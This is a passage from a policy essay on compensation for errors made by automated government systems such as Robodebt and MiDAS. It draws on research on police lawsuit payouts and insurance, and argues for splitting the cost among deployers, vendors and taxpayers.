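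Rosenthal, in *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability*, accepts that governments respond to politics but argues that damages therefore do affect them, because politicians can't spend that money on things they think will win votes. He points out that legislatures keep passing laws to protect governments from being sued, which suggests that payouts hurt them.

Rosenthal still wants to limit ordinary claims, because payouts burden innocent taxpayers and public service users. He sees little need for damages where voters will punish carelessness anyway. But the victims of Robodebt and MiDAS were welfare claimants and unemployed workers, who were scattered across the electorate and easy to portray as cheats. Voters were slow to defend them, so even Rosenthal's reasoning seems to favour liability in such cases.

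Research on US police departments gives the best evidence of who bears the cost of a payout. Schwartz (2016), in *How Governments Pay*, examined 100 cities, counties and states. In half of them, the police agency contributed to the cost of lawsuits or insurance, and in the other half the government paid everything from central funds. Her earlier research found that officers personally paid 0.02 per cent of the more than $735 million awarded over six years.

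When agencies paid part of lawsuit costs from their own budgets, it often made no practical difference. According to the LPE Project, Minneapolis gives its police department money for lawsuits in the annual budget and covers any excess from central funds, so the department apparently doesn't have to cut anything. Even very large payouts can be easy for a city to absorb. Schwartz told CBS News that New York City can pay out hundreds of millions of dollars and still spend less than 1 per cent of its budget.

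Lawsuits posed a much greater threat to some small police forces, even when those forces contributed nothing to the payouts. Their insurers could demand changes in policy or staff after repeated lawsuits, and forces that refused have lost their insurance and closed. Schwartz found little evidence on whether financial pressure improves behaviour. Some officials said it motivated them, while others said they would have reduced risks anyway.

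Clark (2026), in *Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight*, studied what happened when one city's insurance costs came to depend more on its own claims record. Vallejo, California, belonged to a pool of local governments whose contributions depended largely on payroll. After Vallejo's claims rose to 266 per cent of the expected level, the pool sharply increased the share of each claim that the city had to pay. Vallejo left the pool in July 2018 for an insurer with a much larger deductible and rapidly rising premiums, and it appointed a risk manager.

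Clark compared Vallejo's police with a weighted mix of other Californian forces that had followed a similar path before the change. He estimates that Vallejo's police then solved about 30 more violent crimes a month, nearly double the earlier rate. Complaints from the public fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019, while investigations opened by the department itself rose from 6 to 12. This fits the theory that a visible bill changes how an organisation works. But this is only one city, the new risk manager may explain part of the improvement, and the number of crimes solved doesn't measure whether police mistreated fewer people.

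Payouts are also an unreliable measure of an agency's conduct. *Is Police Behavior Getting Worse?* (Ouss and Rappaport, 2020) analysed 23 years of insurance claims against about 350 police agencies. In the last decade of that period, lawsuits and payouts rose while insurance claims fell. Juries may have become more generous, or lawyers more willing to sue. An agency that pays more for the same conduct learns little about which decisions to fix.

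The size of a payout seems to matter less than whether someone with power over the system notices it. The Dutch recovery agency, for example, stayed behind schedule despite its penalties for late decisions. Beach complained that ministers and departments were insulated from the consequences of Robodebt, an arrangement much like the one in Minneapolis.

### Dividing the cost between deployer, vendor and taxpayer

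A victim should normally be able to claim compensation from the deployer, which made the decision and has the records. The deployer and vendor can then divide the cost between them. As far as possible, it should fall on whoever could have prevented the error most cheaply.

Suppose a vendor could fix a fault for £50,000, while the deployer could catch the resulting errors only by spending £300,000 on manual checks. The expected compensation for those errors is £200,000. If the deployer has to pay all of it, paying is cheaper than checking. The deployer could pay the vendor to fix the fault, but only if it knows the fault exists. The vendor will fix the fault if the contract makes it liable for the full compensation, but if its liability is capped at £30,000, paying the cap is cheaper than the fix.

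A deployer that passes the whole bill on to the vendor has no financial reason to listen to complaints. If it kept 20 per cent of a £200,000 bill, it would pay £40,000 and the vendor £160,000, which is still more than enough to make the vendor fix the fault. The deployer should pay the whole bill when the error comes from its own policy, as with Robodebt's averaging. It should also do so when it ignored the vendor's advice, as Michigan did when CSG told it to explain that its questionnaire concerned fraud.

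Control can also change over time. If the vendor caused the English speed camera errors, it should pay for those made before National Highways received its first warning. National Highways should pay for the roughly 500 that probably followed, since it could have stopped them by switching off the data. A contract that set out this division in advance would give a vendor a reason to report a fault as soon as it finds one.

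Taxpayers have little control over automated decisions but usually pay the most when they are wrong. Refusing to compensate victims would leave the loss with people who had even less control. Making officials pay personally would spare taxpayers, but few officials could afford it. Officials would also stop acting in doubtful cases if they faced financial ruin for acting wrongly but no penalty for wrongly failing to act.

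Charging the agency's own budget, without a central top-up, is more promising. But the agency might recover the money by cutting the staff who answer the phone, which would harm claimants a second time. It may be better to count the costs earlier, when ministers decide whether to approve a system. Robodebt went to Cabinet as part of a package forecast to save A$1.7 billion. A finance ministry could require an agency to subtract the likely refunds, compensation and appeal costs from such a forecast, using an independent estimate of the error rate, before the agency could spend any of the expected savings.
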